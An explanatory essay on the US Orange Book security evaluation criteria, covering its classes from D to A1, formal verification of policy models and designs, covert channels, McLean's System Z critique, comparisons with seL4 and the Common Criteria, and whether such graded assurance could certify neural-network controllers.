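# Can the Orange Book's graded assurance, with formal verification at the top, certify learned AI components?

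## What did the Orange Book require at each class?

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC) is a US military standard for rating the security of computer systems. The Department of Defense (1985) issued the final text in December 1985, replacing an August 1983 version whose orange cover gave the standard its usual name, the Orange Book. The standard has seven classes, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). Each higher class requires more protective features, stronger evidence that they work, or, usually, both. At A1 the evidence includes formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its formal specification. A formal specification states the required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning.

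*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the scheme later fell largely out of use. The idea of classes with increasing assurance, and formal proof at the highest, is still around, and it has an obvious appeal for anyone who must approve a machine steered by a neural network. Whether it can work for such machines depends on what each class required, and those requirements are more complicated than the usual summary of them.

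### Different clearances, one computer

Early computers ran one user's job after another, and agencies with secrets kept the machine in a locked vault. Time-sharing ended that arrangement in the 1960s by letting several people work on the same computer at once from terminals in different buildings. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that different users' programs and data sat side by side in main memory, and the operators could not see who was at the terminals. Universities worried mainly about one program accidentally overwriting another, but the armed services also had to stop one program from reading another's data. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 that programs "must be considered to be hostile".

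Lipner gives two cases from the US Air Force. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. So it wanted one mainframe that could hold classified information while people with no clearance were logged in. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. In 1970 a panel under the computer scientist Willis Ware concluded that the technology of the day could not make a system with uncleared users safe for classified data. A second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, reported in 1972 that going without such systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

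Repairing existing systems did not look promising, because every time a "tiger team" of authorised attackers had tried to get past the controls of one, it had succeeded. Marvin Schaefer took part in such work and later helped to write the Orange Book. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he reports that after vendors patched the flaws, a new team usually found others, often of a completely different kind. When a team found nothing, that mostly reflected the team's own limits. The people who wrote the criteria therefore knew from experience that a clean test result was weak evidence.

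The Orange Book sought to guarantee two kinds of access control. Under *discretionary* access control, users decide who may share their files. Under *mandatory* access control, the system compares the requester's clearance with the data's label, and no user can override the result. A program may read data only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. The write rule guards against Trojan horses, which are useful programs with hidden functions. Without it, such a program could run on behalf of a Top Secret user and copy what it read into an unclassified file.

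### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Anderson's panel proposed to put all of this checking in one place, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program, and it has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It always runs. No access goes round it.
3. It is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness the evaluators can assure.

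Schaefer reproduces the panel's reasons. A check that an attacker can alter is worthless. Any program that is allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. If nobody can establish that the mechanism works in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system.

Few real systems had such a neat core, so the Orange Book uses a broader term. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software on which enforcement of the security policy depends. Anything outside it can be faulty or even malicious without breaking the policy. The TCB can be small in a system built around a reference monitor, but when a vendor has added security to an existing operating system, it covers most of that system. The Department of Defense reasoned that such a system belonged in the lower classes because evaluators could judge it only by test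 results, and no test of anything so complex is exhaustive. Anderson's third requirement is missing from the lower classes but returns at class B3, so Schaefer is only partly right in thinking that the broader term gave it up.

Each Orange Book rating, such as B2, covers both functionality and assurance. *Functionality* means the protective features a system has, and *assurance* means the strength of the grounds for believing that they work. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the distinction with two identical-looking painted picnic tables, one of treated lumber and one of untreated. They seat the same number of people, but only the treated one will last. A buyer cannot see the difference, so evaluators rely on indirect signs such as development practice, documents, analysis and test records.

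### From D to A1

Some of the people involved opposed bundling features and assurance together. A report from the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, proposed that developers pick features and assurance measures from a menu to suit each application. Roger Schell, deputy director of the Defense Department's new computer security centre, argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot be expected to compare competing technical ideas, so they needed one ordered list. Schaefer reports that this argument settled the matter, and that a colleague then modelled the labels on bond ratings. The numbers rise within each letter, which left no room to add a weaker entry class later.

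Each row of the table lists only what a class adds to the next lower class. A *covert channel* is a route by which one program passes information to another in violation of the policy, for example by filling and emptying a shared disk in a pattern. A *trusted path* is a direct connection between the user and the TCB that other software cannot imitate. A *descriptive top-level specification* describes in ordinary language what the TCB does at its interface, including its error messages. A *formal top-level specification* (FTLS) does the same in a formal mathematical language.

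| Class | Features | Testing | Documents and control of changes | Formal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | None | None | None |
| C1 | Login; sharing of files at users' discretion | Mechanisms work as documented; no obvious bypass | User guide, administrator's manual, test records, design description | None |
| C2 | Access control down to the single user; audit trail; no leftover data in reused storage | Search for obvious flaws in isolation and in the protection of audit and login data | Procedures for audit files | None |
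| B1 | Sensitivity labels; mandatory access control; separate address spaces | Expert team analyses design, source code and object code; removal of flaws, then a retest | Description of the policy model and why it suffices | Optional: the policy model may be informal or formal |
| B2 | Mandatory control of all resources; trusted path for login; modular TCB | Relative resistance to penetration; match with the descriptive specification; search for covert storage channels | Descriptive specification; configuration management; account of how the TCB implements the reference monitor | Formal policy model, proven consistent with its axioms and sufficient to enforce the policy |
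| B3 | Lists of people denied access; alarms; safe recovery after failure; minimal TCB | Resistance to penetration; no design flaws and few coding flaws; search for all covert channels | Informal demonstration that the implementation matches the descriptive specification | None new |
| A1 | None | Match with the FTLS | Change control over the whole life cycle; trusted distribution; record of the mapping from FTLS to source code | FTLS; formal and informal evidence that it agrees with the policy model; formal analysis of covert channels |

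To keep the classes realistic, the drafters matched them to real systems. Schaefer records that in the May 1982 draft, Unix was the candidate for C1, an IBM mainframe with an add-on security package for C2, and the commercial version of the Multics operating system for B2. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer, was one of four candidates for A1. The draft also had a class A2, for systems with a verified implementation, but it had no candidate, and the drafters dropped it as beyond the state of the art.

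Not every table entry reflects a careful judgement about risk. The drafters put lists of people denied access at B3 because they had ruled out the other classes: B1 was to add only labels, B2 was already hard enough, and A1 was to differ from B3 only in its formal work. Schaefer now considers the placement a mistake. The entries are also terse, and the government followed them with a series of companion guides in other colours. The catalogue of NIST (1985), the US standards institute, lists a Purple Book on formal verification systems and a Lavender Book on trusted distribution.

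The Orange Book required testing and documentation at every class from C1 to A1, and these requirements grew heavier on the way up, so the vendors who had to supply a proof also faced the most testing. People often summarise the classes as testing at the bottom and proof at the top, and the standard's introduction encourages this by describing assurance in the lower classes as coming mostly from testing. For a system in division C (classes C1 and C2), the Department of Defense expected the evaluators to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend at least twenty hours at the machine. The minimum rose to fifteen attacks and thirty hours per team member in division B, and to twenty-five attacks and fifty hours per team member, over three to six months, in division A.

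Formal work starts before A1. At B1 the vendor may supply either a formal or an informal model of the security policy. At B2 the model must be formal, meaning that it describes mathematically the system's possible states, the steps between them and what counts as secure. The vendor must also prove that a system which starts in a secure state and meets the model's assumptions stays secure at every later step. This proof is about the policy, not the particular design. A1 extends the formal work to the design through the FTLS, but the link from the FTLS to the running code remains informal.

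A1 adds no security features to those of B3, and the standard describes the two classes as "functionally equivalent". They differ in the evidence required and in A1's tighter control of the product. At A1 the vendor must keep the formal model, the specifications, the code and the security-relevant hardware under change control for the whole life of the system. Customers must have a way to confirm that the copy they receive exactly matches the master copy. The step from B3 to A1 is therefore the only one at which the Orange Book raises assurance without adding security features, and it matters most for the comparison with learned components.

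A rating also covered only the product in isolation, so the officials who approved a system for a given site still had to weigh its users, data and surroundings. The Department of Defense uses *certification* to mean that later assessment of a system in its setting. A machine that moves about in the world needs both a product rating and an assessment in its setting.

### Neural networks and neural controllers

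The Orange Book expects evaluators to reinterpret its feature requirements for process control computers and other embedded systems, but not its assurance requirements, which are meant to apply to everything from "dedicated controllers" to large shared machines. In 1985 a controller was usually a program or circuit that somebody had designed in detail. Some controllers are now learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

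The usual learned component is a neural network. It is a mathematical function made up of many small units, arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the *weights*, adds them up together with a constant, the *bias*, and passes on the result. In the common ReLU unit ("rectified linear unit") a negative result becomes zero:

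output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a single unit sets how hard a car brakes. Its inputs are the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. The weights are −0.1 and 0.5, and the bias is 1. With a gap of 30 and a closing speed of 6, the sum is −3 + 3 + 1 = 1, and the car brakes with force 1. With a gap of 60 and the same closing speed, the sum is −2, so the unit outputs zero and the car does not brake. A person can read this unit as a rule. A practical network may have thousands of units or far more, and a person can't read it this way, even though no unit in it is more complicated than this one.

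A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from random values and runs the network on examples, such as road situations paired with what a good driver did, or lets it drive in a simulator and scores the outcome. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the score, changes all of them slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a long list of numbers that did well in training, with no reasons given for their values.

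After training, the developer usually *freezes* the weights. The network is then a fixed function, and evaluators can examine it as they would any other program. A network that went on learning in service would change from one day to the next.

A *neural controller* is a neural network that turns measurements into commands to a machine many times a second. Each command changes what the sensors measure next, so the controller and the machine act on each other in a *closed loop*. A slightly wrong command may do no harm at first but lead, seconds later, to a state from which no command can recover.

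A learned component can always be tested, but the Orange Book gave only its lower ratings on the basis of test results alone. Even at C1, the vendor has to explain how a philosophy of protection carries over into the design, and it is unclear how anyone would explain a list of weights in that way. From B2 upwards, the vendor needs tools that compare a new version with the old one and confirm that it contains only the intended changes, but retraining a network can change every weight at once. The specifications required at the upper classes assume that someone can write down what the component must do, and developers often train a network because they cannot. A proof needs that specification and also a component simple enough to analyse.

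## What did class A1 prove, and what did it leave unproved?

The proof at class A1 covered the design of a system's security mechanism, not the program that ran on the machine. Several steps lie between a security policy and a running computer, and the Department of Defense set five criteria for them:

1. A formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the model is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
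2. An FTLS, the formal description of what the TCB does at its interface.
3. A demonstration that the FTLS agrees with the model, by formal techniques where tools exist and by informal ones elsewhere.
4. An informal demonstration that the hardware, firmware and software agree with the FTLS.
5. A formal analysis of covert channels, with a justification for each one that remains.

### The policy model

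Two MITRE researchers, Bell and LaPadula, published the most widely accepted model in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). A two-level version is enough to show how the proof works.

Let Secret be 1 and Unclassified be 0, and give every program and every file one of these levels. The state of the machine is a list of the accesses in progress, such as "the editor is reading the war plan". The read and write rules of mandatory access control decide what may be on the list:

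- A program may read a file only if level(program) ≥ level(file).
- A program may write to a file only if level(program) ≤ level(file).

A state is secure if every entry on the list obeys its rule. The machine starts in a secure state because its list is empty. After that, only two things can happen. A program can end an access, which removes an entry without making any other entry break a rule. Or a program can request a new access, which the TCB adds only if it passes the check. The existing entries still obey their rules because no level has changed. Every permitted step from a secure state therefore leads to another secure state, so by induction the machine stays secure after any number of steps, whatever the programs do.

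The rules also stop leaks that pass through several programs. Whenever a program copies data from file A to file B, level(A) ≤ level(program) ≤ level(B), so no series of copies can move information to a lower level.

Bell and LaPadula called their general result the Basic Security Theorem. Their full model also includes permissions that users grant each other. It lets levels change, provided the system withdraws any access that breaks the rules under the new levels.

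Real systems needed exceptions as well. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of the program that manages printing, which must read Top Secret documents and also send Unclassified ones to an Unclassified print queue. The write rule forbids this. Designers exempted such programs from the rule as "trusted subjects" and then had to show separately that none of them would mix levels, so more software needed proof.

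### From the model to the specification

The FTLS had to cover any hardware whose properties were visible at the TCB's interface, but strictly internal mechanisms needed only a clear description. Even so, an FTLS could be long. Digital Equipment Corporation's security kernel for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 executable statements, and its FTLS would have exceeded 12,000 lines if the developers had finished it.

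Vendors had to use a proof tool endorsed by the National Computer Security Center, the government's evaluation body, to show that the FTLS agreed with the model. *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (Mayer and Lu, 1989) set out the centre's requirements for such tools. Each tool needed a specification language, a processor that turned specifications into conjectures, and a reasoning mechanism that proved the conjectures or checked a proof of them. It also had to let users validate a finished proof independently of the reasoning mechanism, since a faulty mechanism might accept a false theorem.

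The tools limited what vendors could prove. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an account of the work that describes the tools as slow and unable to process a complex specification completely. People did many parts of the analysis by hand, relying on the criterion's allowance for informal techniques.

### From the specification to the code

The vendor linked the FTLS to the program informally, by matching elements of one with elements of the other. This link could be weak in practice. On early projects at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, one team wrote the formal specification while another wrote the code, which was finished first. The programmers had departed from the design without updating the documents, so the specifiers derived the FTLS from the code. A specification written this way may still expose a breach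 of the policy, but it comes too late to guide the design. On a later project, Blacker, the company had the formal team review the programmers' code and design documents, and the team found problems early.

In 1985 Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading automatic theorem prover, called verifying only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a program deserves no trust until somebody has shown that it implements the verified design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International defended the practice. He argued that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, so the immediate benefit comes from finding flaws in the design. He also said that proving everything takes so long that the vendor is three or four versions ahead by the time the proofs are finished.

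Neumann was probably right about where to spend limited effort, but that does not answer Boyer and Moore's complaint, which was about what a buyer may conclude from the rating. An A1 rating gave strong grounds to believe that the design obeyed the policy model, but only informal grounds to believe that the product followed the design.

### Covert channels

The Basic Security Theorem covers only the kinds of access defined in the model, and programs can communicate in other ways. Suppose a Secret program and an Unclassified program both use an Unclassified file, and the system blocks writes to a file while another program is reading it. The Secret program can send a message by starting and stopping its reads. The Unclassified program keeps trying to write, and records each refusal as a 1 and each success as a 0. Information passes from Secret to Unclassified without either program breaking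 a rule.

This is a *storage channel*, because the lock on the file holds the signal. In a *timing channel*, the signal is a delay. For example, one program might occupy the processor until a chosen moment, and the other can note when it next gets to run. A1 required vendors to use formal methods in the search for covert channels but accepted informal methods for timing channels. Vendors also had to measure or estimate the maximum capacity of every channel found.

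Developers had learned in the 1970s that they could not remove every covert channel from a shared machine, and that closing channels often slowed the machine badly for legitimate users. An A1 system could therefore have known leaks, as long as the vendor had documented and justified them.

### Class A2 and "Beyond Class (A1)"

Some of the people behind the criteria had hoped to go further than class A1. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed a scale on which level 4 required proof of a detailed specification, level 5 extended the proof to the source code, and level 6 extended the analysis to the compiled code. Lipner found that all three drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, "Verified Implementation", which the drafters later dropped. It would have required proof of the source code and a development team with security clearances.

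The main obstacle was labour. One of the few completed code proofs covered a network program of just over 4,000 lines. Judging by that project, a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day, so one person would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify the 10,000 lines of SCOMP's kernel. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

The published book has a short section in place of A2, called "Beyond Class (A1)", on possible further requirements. It lists formal verification of the source code, attention to the correctness of compilers and hardware, test cases generated automatically from the formal specification, and development by cleared staff in a trusted facility. The Department of Defense noted that, in its experience, code proofs succeed only when the lowest-level specification corresponds closely to the code.

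### What proof of an implementation took

The first operating-system kernel with such a proof was seL4. It is a microkernel, so it keeps only a minimum of functions in the privileged core and leaves file systems, device drivers and other services to ordinary programs outside it. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the original proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof script and 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable frameworks. The kernel now runs in mass-produced electric cars and has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and its proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

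Eleven person-years for 8,500 lines is three or four lines per working day, which is within the range for the early 1980s. The comparison is rough because the languages and theorems differ, but it suggests that specialists did not become much faster. The designers' decision to leave almost everything out of the kernel mattered more than any gain in speed. Heiser notes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification five times as long needs about twenty-five times the work. Splitting a system into independent modules can reduce this effort, but a minimal kernel has few independent parts.

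The central theorem is *functional correctness*, which states that the C code does what the specification says. Further proofs show that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. A separate automatic tool proves that the compiled program has the same meaning as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The table compares this evidence with what A1 required.

| Step | Class A1 | seL4 |
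|---|---|---|
| Policy to specification | Formal proof where tools allowed, informal argument elsewhere | Formal proof |
| Specification to source code | Informal mapping and tests | Formal proof |
| Source code to compiled code | Expert analysis and tests | Formal proof on some processors |
| Start-up | Documented procedures for a secure start | Assumed correct |
| Hardware | In the FTLS if visible at the interface; periodic checks in operation | Assumed correct |
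| Storage channels | Formal search; justification of those that remain | Formal proof for channels inside the kernel |
| Timing channels | Search, by informal methods if necessary | Not covered |

How much of this applies depends on the processor and the configuration. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, has announced that the verification firm Proofcraft has finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Heiser had listed that proof as pending in March 2026. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof about compiled code only for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

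Heiser says all the proofs apply to a single processor core, and he expects a proof for the real-time version in 2027. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* adds that no verified configuration covers start-up, debugging interfaces or the translation of memory addresses for devices. The proofs also assume a small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct. The guarantees no longer hold if the hardware is faulty or an attacker can make it misbehave.

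Timing channels are still a gap in formal verification four decades after the Orange Book. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that works on the seL4 proofs, acknowledges that its hardware model does not capture every information channel, so the confidentiality theorem holds only for the channels in the model. A June 2026 talk by a member of the group, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), was still about clearing obstacles to a proof about timing.

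### System Z

All these proofs take a definition of security as given. In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem can be proved even for a bad definition. He reversed the write rule so that programs could write to files at or below their own level, which would let a program copy secrets into a file that anyone can read. He then proved the same theorem by the same reasoning. The two-level example shows why this is possible. If the list starts empty and the TCB adds only entries that pass the check, every entry on the list passes the check, whatever the check is.

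*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes an imaginary computer, System Z, that meets Bell and LaPadula's own definition of a secure state. Whenever a program requests access to a file, System Z lowers every program and every file to the lowest level and grants the request. If an Unclassified program requests the war plan, the war plan becomes Unclassified and the program reads it. All levels are now equal, so every access obeys both rules in the definition. System Z therefore starts in a secure state and remains in one, even though it gives every program access to any file it requests.

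Some defenders replied that the model implicitly includes *tranquility*, a principle that forbids changes to the level of a file in use. McLean answered that the 1976 report on the model does not mention the principle and that one of the report's own rules violates it. Others pointed to the report's detailed rules for the Multics operating system, which would exclude System Z. But Bell and LaPadula had presented those rules as a solution that was "in no sense unique". Still others asked "Who cares?" McLean thought that so much disagreement about the field's standard model was itself concerning. He also used the example to criticize the Orange Book, which credited this kind of design verification with protecting classified information effectively.

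The model's co-author replied the following year. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, compared a security model to Newton's theory of gravitation, an abstraction that leaves things out on purpose. His definition of security covered three stated properties and did not claim to cover everything that people mean by the word. Anyone who wanted to exclude System Z could add tranquility, which he and LaPadula had stated in 1973. (McLean was working from the 1976 report, so both were right about what they had read.)

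Bell also described a case in which a designer would want System Z's rule. Soldiers on forward observation carry a computer that must destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture them. It overwrites every file and then relabels the blank files as Unclassified. The model does not represent the overwriting, so it shows only the relabelling of every file.

This is a good defence of the model as an aid to designers, but Bell accepts that a system with this rule meets the model's definition of security, which is the point that matters for certification. Whether the rule is an emergency feature or a complete breach depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the files are blank and who may give the order. In Bell's account, a person notices the odd rule and asks the designer whether she meant it. System Z would probably have failed an Orange Book evaluation even though the theorem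 did not rule it out, because experts also studied the design and attacked the product.

Heiser accepts the same limit for seL4. Proofs of confidentiality, integrity and availability bring its specification closer to what people want from a kernel, but no proof can show that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

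## Did grading by assurance work for conventional software?

The people who wrote the Orange Book expected vendors to climb it. A vendor would get an existing operating system rated at class C2, add labels and mandatory access control to reach B1, and meanwhile build new systems for B2 and above. Staff at the National Computer Security Center called B1 "training wheels". Few vendors got past it. Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998:

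| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

C2 and B1 account for 60 of the 76 evaluations. The number of products is smaller, because a new version of a rated product could count as a separate evaluation. Progress was also slow. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had a rating of B2 or higher, and the busiest year was 1994, with 17 evaluations.

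Products still rarely moved up to a higher assurance level after other countries set up their own schemes. Smith (2013) found in *TCSEC*, using records of government evaluations between 1984 and 2006, that very few products ever changed level.

### The A1 systems and the VAX kernel

At least three systems reached A1. Honeywell's SCOMP, rated in 1985, began as a front end connecting users' terminals to a Multics mainframe. Honeywell later completed it as a secure minicomputer with a Unix-like operating system. Blacker, rated in 1991, was a set of devices that protected traffic on the Defense Data Network. Schaefer also names GEMSOS, the kernel of the Gemini Trusted Network Processor, which earned its rating as a network component that enforces mandatory access control.

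Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3. A1 adds no security features to B3, so the estimate suggests that the extra assurance alone would have added little demand.

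Digital Equipment Corporation made the most ambitious attempt by a large vendor. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel that divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines. Each behaved like a complete computer and could run VMS or ULTRIX-32, Digital's ordinary operating systems. The kernel kept the virtual machines apart and controlled what they shared, so customers could separate sensitive data without giving up their existing programs.

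Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full external field tests did not begin until late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard local network, and prospective customers complained. Many buyers were also replacing shared computers with workstations. US export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems threatened sales even to NATO allies.

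The field tests went well and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager who made the decision, says he did so because the market was too small. IBM also withdrew from this market. It built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting company.

Government buyers did not behave as the standard's designers had hoped. Agencies issued requests for proposals with strict security requirements and later waived them. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force require a B2 system because Multics was the only one available, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other customers demanded A1 where B1 was enough, and at least one asked for the abandoned class A2 to keep its system from becoming obsolete. Most managers at the National Computer Security Center would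 not use the rated products themselves.

### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee issued a policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use class C2 systems. The number of evaluations rose. Lipner thinks the policy worked partly because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could hardly buy one without the rating.

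C2 does not require mandatory access control or any formal work. The policy therefore created demand at the lower end of the scale, where it was least needed. Existing B2 and A1 products went through further evaluations in the 1990s, but vendors started no new systems aimed at B2 or above.

### What counts as a "named object"?

Vendors who did submit products often found that they and the evaluators read the criteria differently. Class C2, for example, requires access control over "named objects (e.g. files and programs)". Operating systems also have channels that running programs use to send each other messages. The criteria do not specify whether these channels are named objects, which determines whether the vendor must add access control and audit records to them.

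The Orange Book's authors had worked in the same small field for years and thought the phrase was clear. But the evaluators were other people, many of them recent graduates. When they asked the authors what a term meant, Schaefer says, the authors often disagreed among themselves. Evaluators and vendors argued such points in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

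The center began to treat its interpretations as case law. Each one went through drafts, comments and revisions that took weeks to years, while the vendor waited to learn which design would pass. According to Schaefer, the rulings always seemed to add requirements, a tendency people called "criteria creep". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the criteria required little design documentation. Lipner notes that vendors then hired people to write documents for the evaluators, and that the vendors' own programmers did not use these documents.

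The drafters had used RACF, IBM's add-on security package, as a model for C2, but in 1984 it received a C1 rating, the only one the center ever gave. Lipner recalls that the main problem was leftover data in reused storage. Schaefer blames the audit requirement, because IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch auditing off to make the system faster.

### Features and assurance on one scale

Another problem was that each Orange Book class combined features with assurance, so a product with excellent evidence could fail for lack of a feature. Schaefer's example is KVM/370, one of the drafters' four candidates for A1. Its kernel separated virtual machines but could not identify individual users within a shared one, so it could not meet the requirements for per-user control and accountability. Schaefer says that KVM/370 would have received a D, the same rating as a system with no useful protection,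 even though its architecture and formal work were suitable for A1.

The combined scale also had no suitable rating for a simple product with very strong evidence. A device with one narrow function, such as a controller, might be much easier to verify than an operating system, but it needed all the features of B3 to reach A1.

The National Research Council reviewed the arguments for and against combined ratings in 1991. Evaluators get faster when they see the same combination repeatedly, and vendors can spread their costs over more customers if everyone asks for the same few products. The ratings also protect inexperienced buyers from poor combinations, such as elaborate access control with no audit trail. But vendors got no credit for anything outside the list. Commercial buyers often cared more about unauthorised changes to data than about secrecy, and the Orange Book did not reward features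 designed to prevent such changes. Fixed combinations were also hard to update. None of the computers rated by then had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. The council recommended separating the two scales somewhat and publishing advice on sensible combinations.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had already drafted a common standard that did this, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The 1990 draft had ten classes of features, F1 to F10. The first five roughly matched the features of C1 to B3, and the others covered matters such as availability and network security. A separate scale for assurance ran from E0 to E6:

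- E1 required testing.
- E2 added control of changes and distribution.
- E3 gave evaluators the detailed design and source code.
- E4 added a rigorous search for vulnerabilities.
- E5 required a demonstrable match between the detailed design and the source code.
- E6 required formal models and descriptions, with a formal demonstration that they agree.

A product could therefore combine C1's features with assurance close to A1's. The vendor stated both in a security target. CESG's *Directory of Infosec Assured Products*, a British government catalogue, explains that this document also describes the environment in which the product will operate.

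The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC at the end of the 1990s and kept the two scales separate. A *protection profile* can set out standard requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. The strength of the evidence is rated on seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The last column of the table shows where version 3.1 of the criteria introduces formal work.

| Level | Official description | Formal work |
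|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | None |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | None |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | None |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | None, but the design must use a structured notation with defined meanings |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy |
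| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal specification of the interface and formal high-level design, with a proof that they agree |

EAL7, like A1, stops at the design and does not require a proof about the source code.

Separating the scales made it possible to certify a simple product at a high level, but few vendors chose to. Smith found 200 to 300 Common Criteria evaluations a year between 2007 and 2013. EAL4 was the most common level, and few evaluations went higher. According to a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, an EAL4 evaluation cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months. Smith estimates that only about 3 to 6 percent of the products that security magazines reviewed in 2003 and 2004 had gone through any evaluation. Schaefer also dislikes the new arrangement, because he thinks that so many slightly different profiles leave even expert buyers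 unable to compare products.

### The retreat from broad evaluation

Common Criteria evaluations at first resembled the earlier ones, with extensive design documents and frequent interpretations. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others. Lipner reports that the member countries eventually concluded that detailed examination brought no benefit. They turned to profiles that specify a product's security features narrowly, along with the tests for each. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would limit evaluations to functional tests of specific features.

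The United States has kept to this approach, even for products that protect classified data. NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a catalogue of such commercial products, relies on evaluations against approved protection profiles. Work on the profiles continues, and evaluators of network devices received updated instructions in November 2025. The government has also begun to set requirements for how vendors develop software. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) traces this change to a 2020 NIST framework and a 2021 executive order.

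Europe still issues certificates at higher levels. *Common criteria certificates*, a list from the test laboratory atsec, includes US certificates from 2023 and 2024 for Apple's operating systems, which show only that the product met a profile. It also includes the EAL5 certificate that Germany's certification body gave in September 2023 to PikeOS, a small kernel that isolates programs sharing a processor from one another. EAL5 is still below the levels that require formal work.

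### Failures of the market and failures of the method

Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making vendors pay attention to security and eventually leading to international cooperation on evaluation. C2 features are now common, although vendors might have added them anyway. But he thinks researchers and vendors wasted a great deal of effort on mandatory access control, formal policy models and documents that few customers wanted. Schaefer still defends the small set of fixed classes. He blames confused procurement, but also the center's own vague wording and slow evaluations.

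Some causes of failure lay outside the method. Export controls, waived requirements and the move from shared computers to workstations would have hurt sales however good the evidence was. Weak demand would also be much less of a problem if a regulator made certification a condition of sale. We can therefore learn little from these causes about whether graded assurance could work for a different technology.

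Delay is harder to classify. Blacker's evaluation took five years, and by the time a typical evaluation ended, the vendor was selling a version several releases newer. Customers who preferred a cheaper, more modern product were therefore reacting partly to the evaluation process. The same would happen with any component that changes faster than evaluators can examine it, and the center never found a way to re-rate changed products in the upper classes.

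The disputes over interpretation are also inherent in the method. Even with a perfect proof about access to objects, someone must decide which parts of the product count as objects. Careful evaluators can disagree about this, and a theorem prover cannot resolve the disagreement.

Most evaluated products had ratings that required no proof, so their poor showing under attack is weaker evidence against formal verification than it looks. Software whose implementation has been proved correct has done much better. The National Academies describe CompCert, a compiler that the French institute INRIA released in 2005 with a proof that its main steps preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011 researchers compared the output of several compilers on randomly generated C programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers and a few in CompCert, all in parts that had no proof at the time.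 Nobody has yet found a bug in the verified parts, and companies including Airbus use the compiler.

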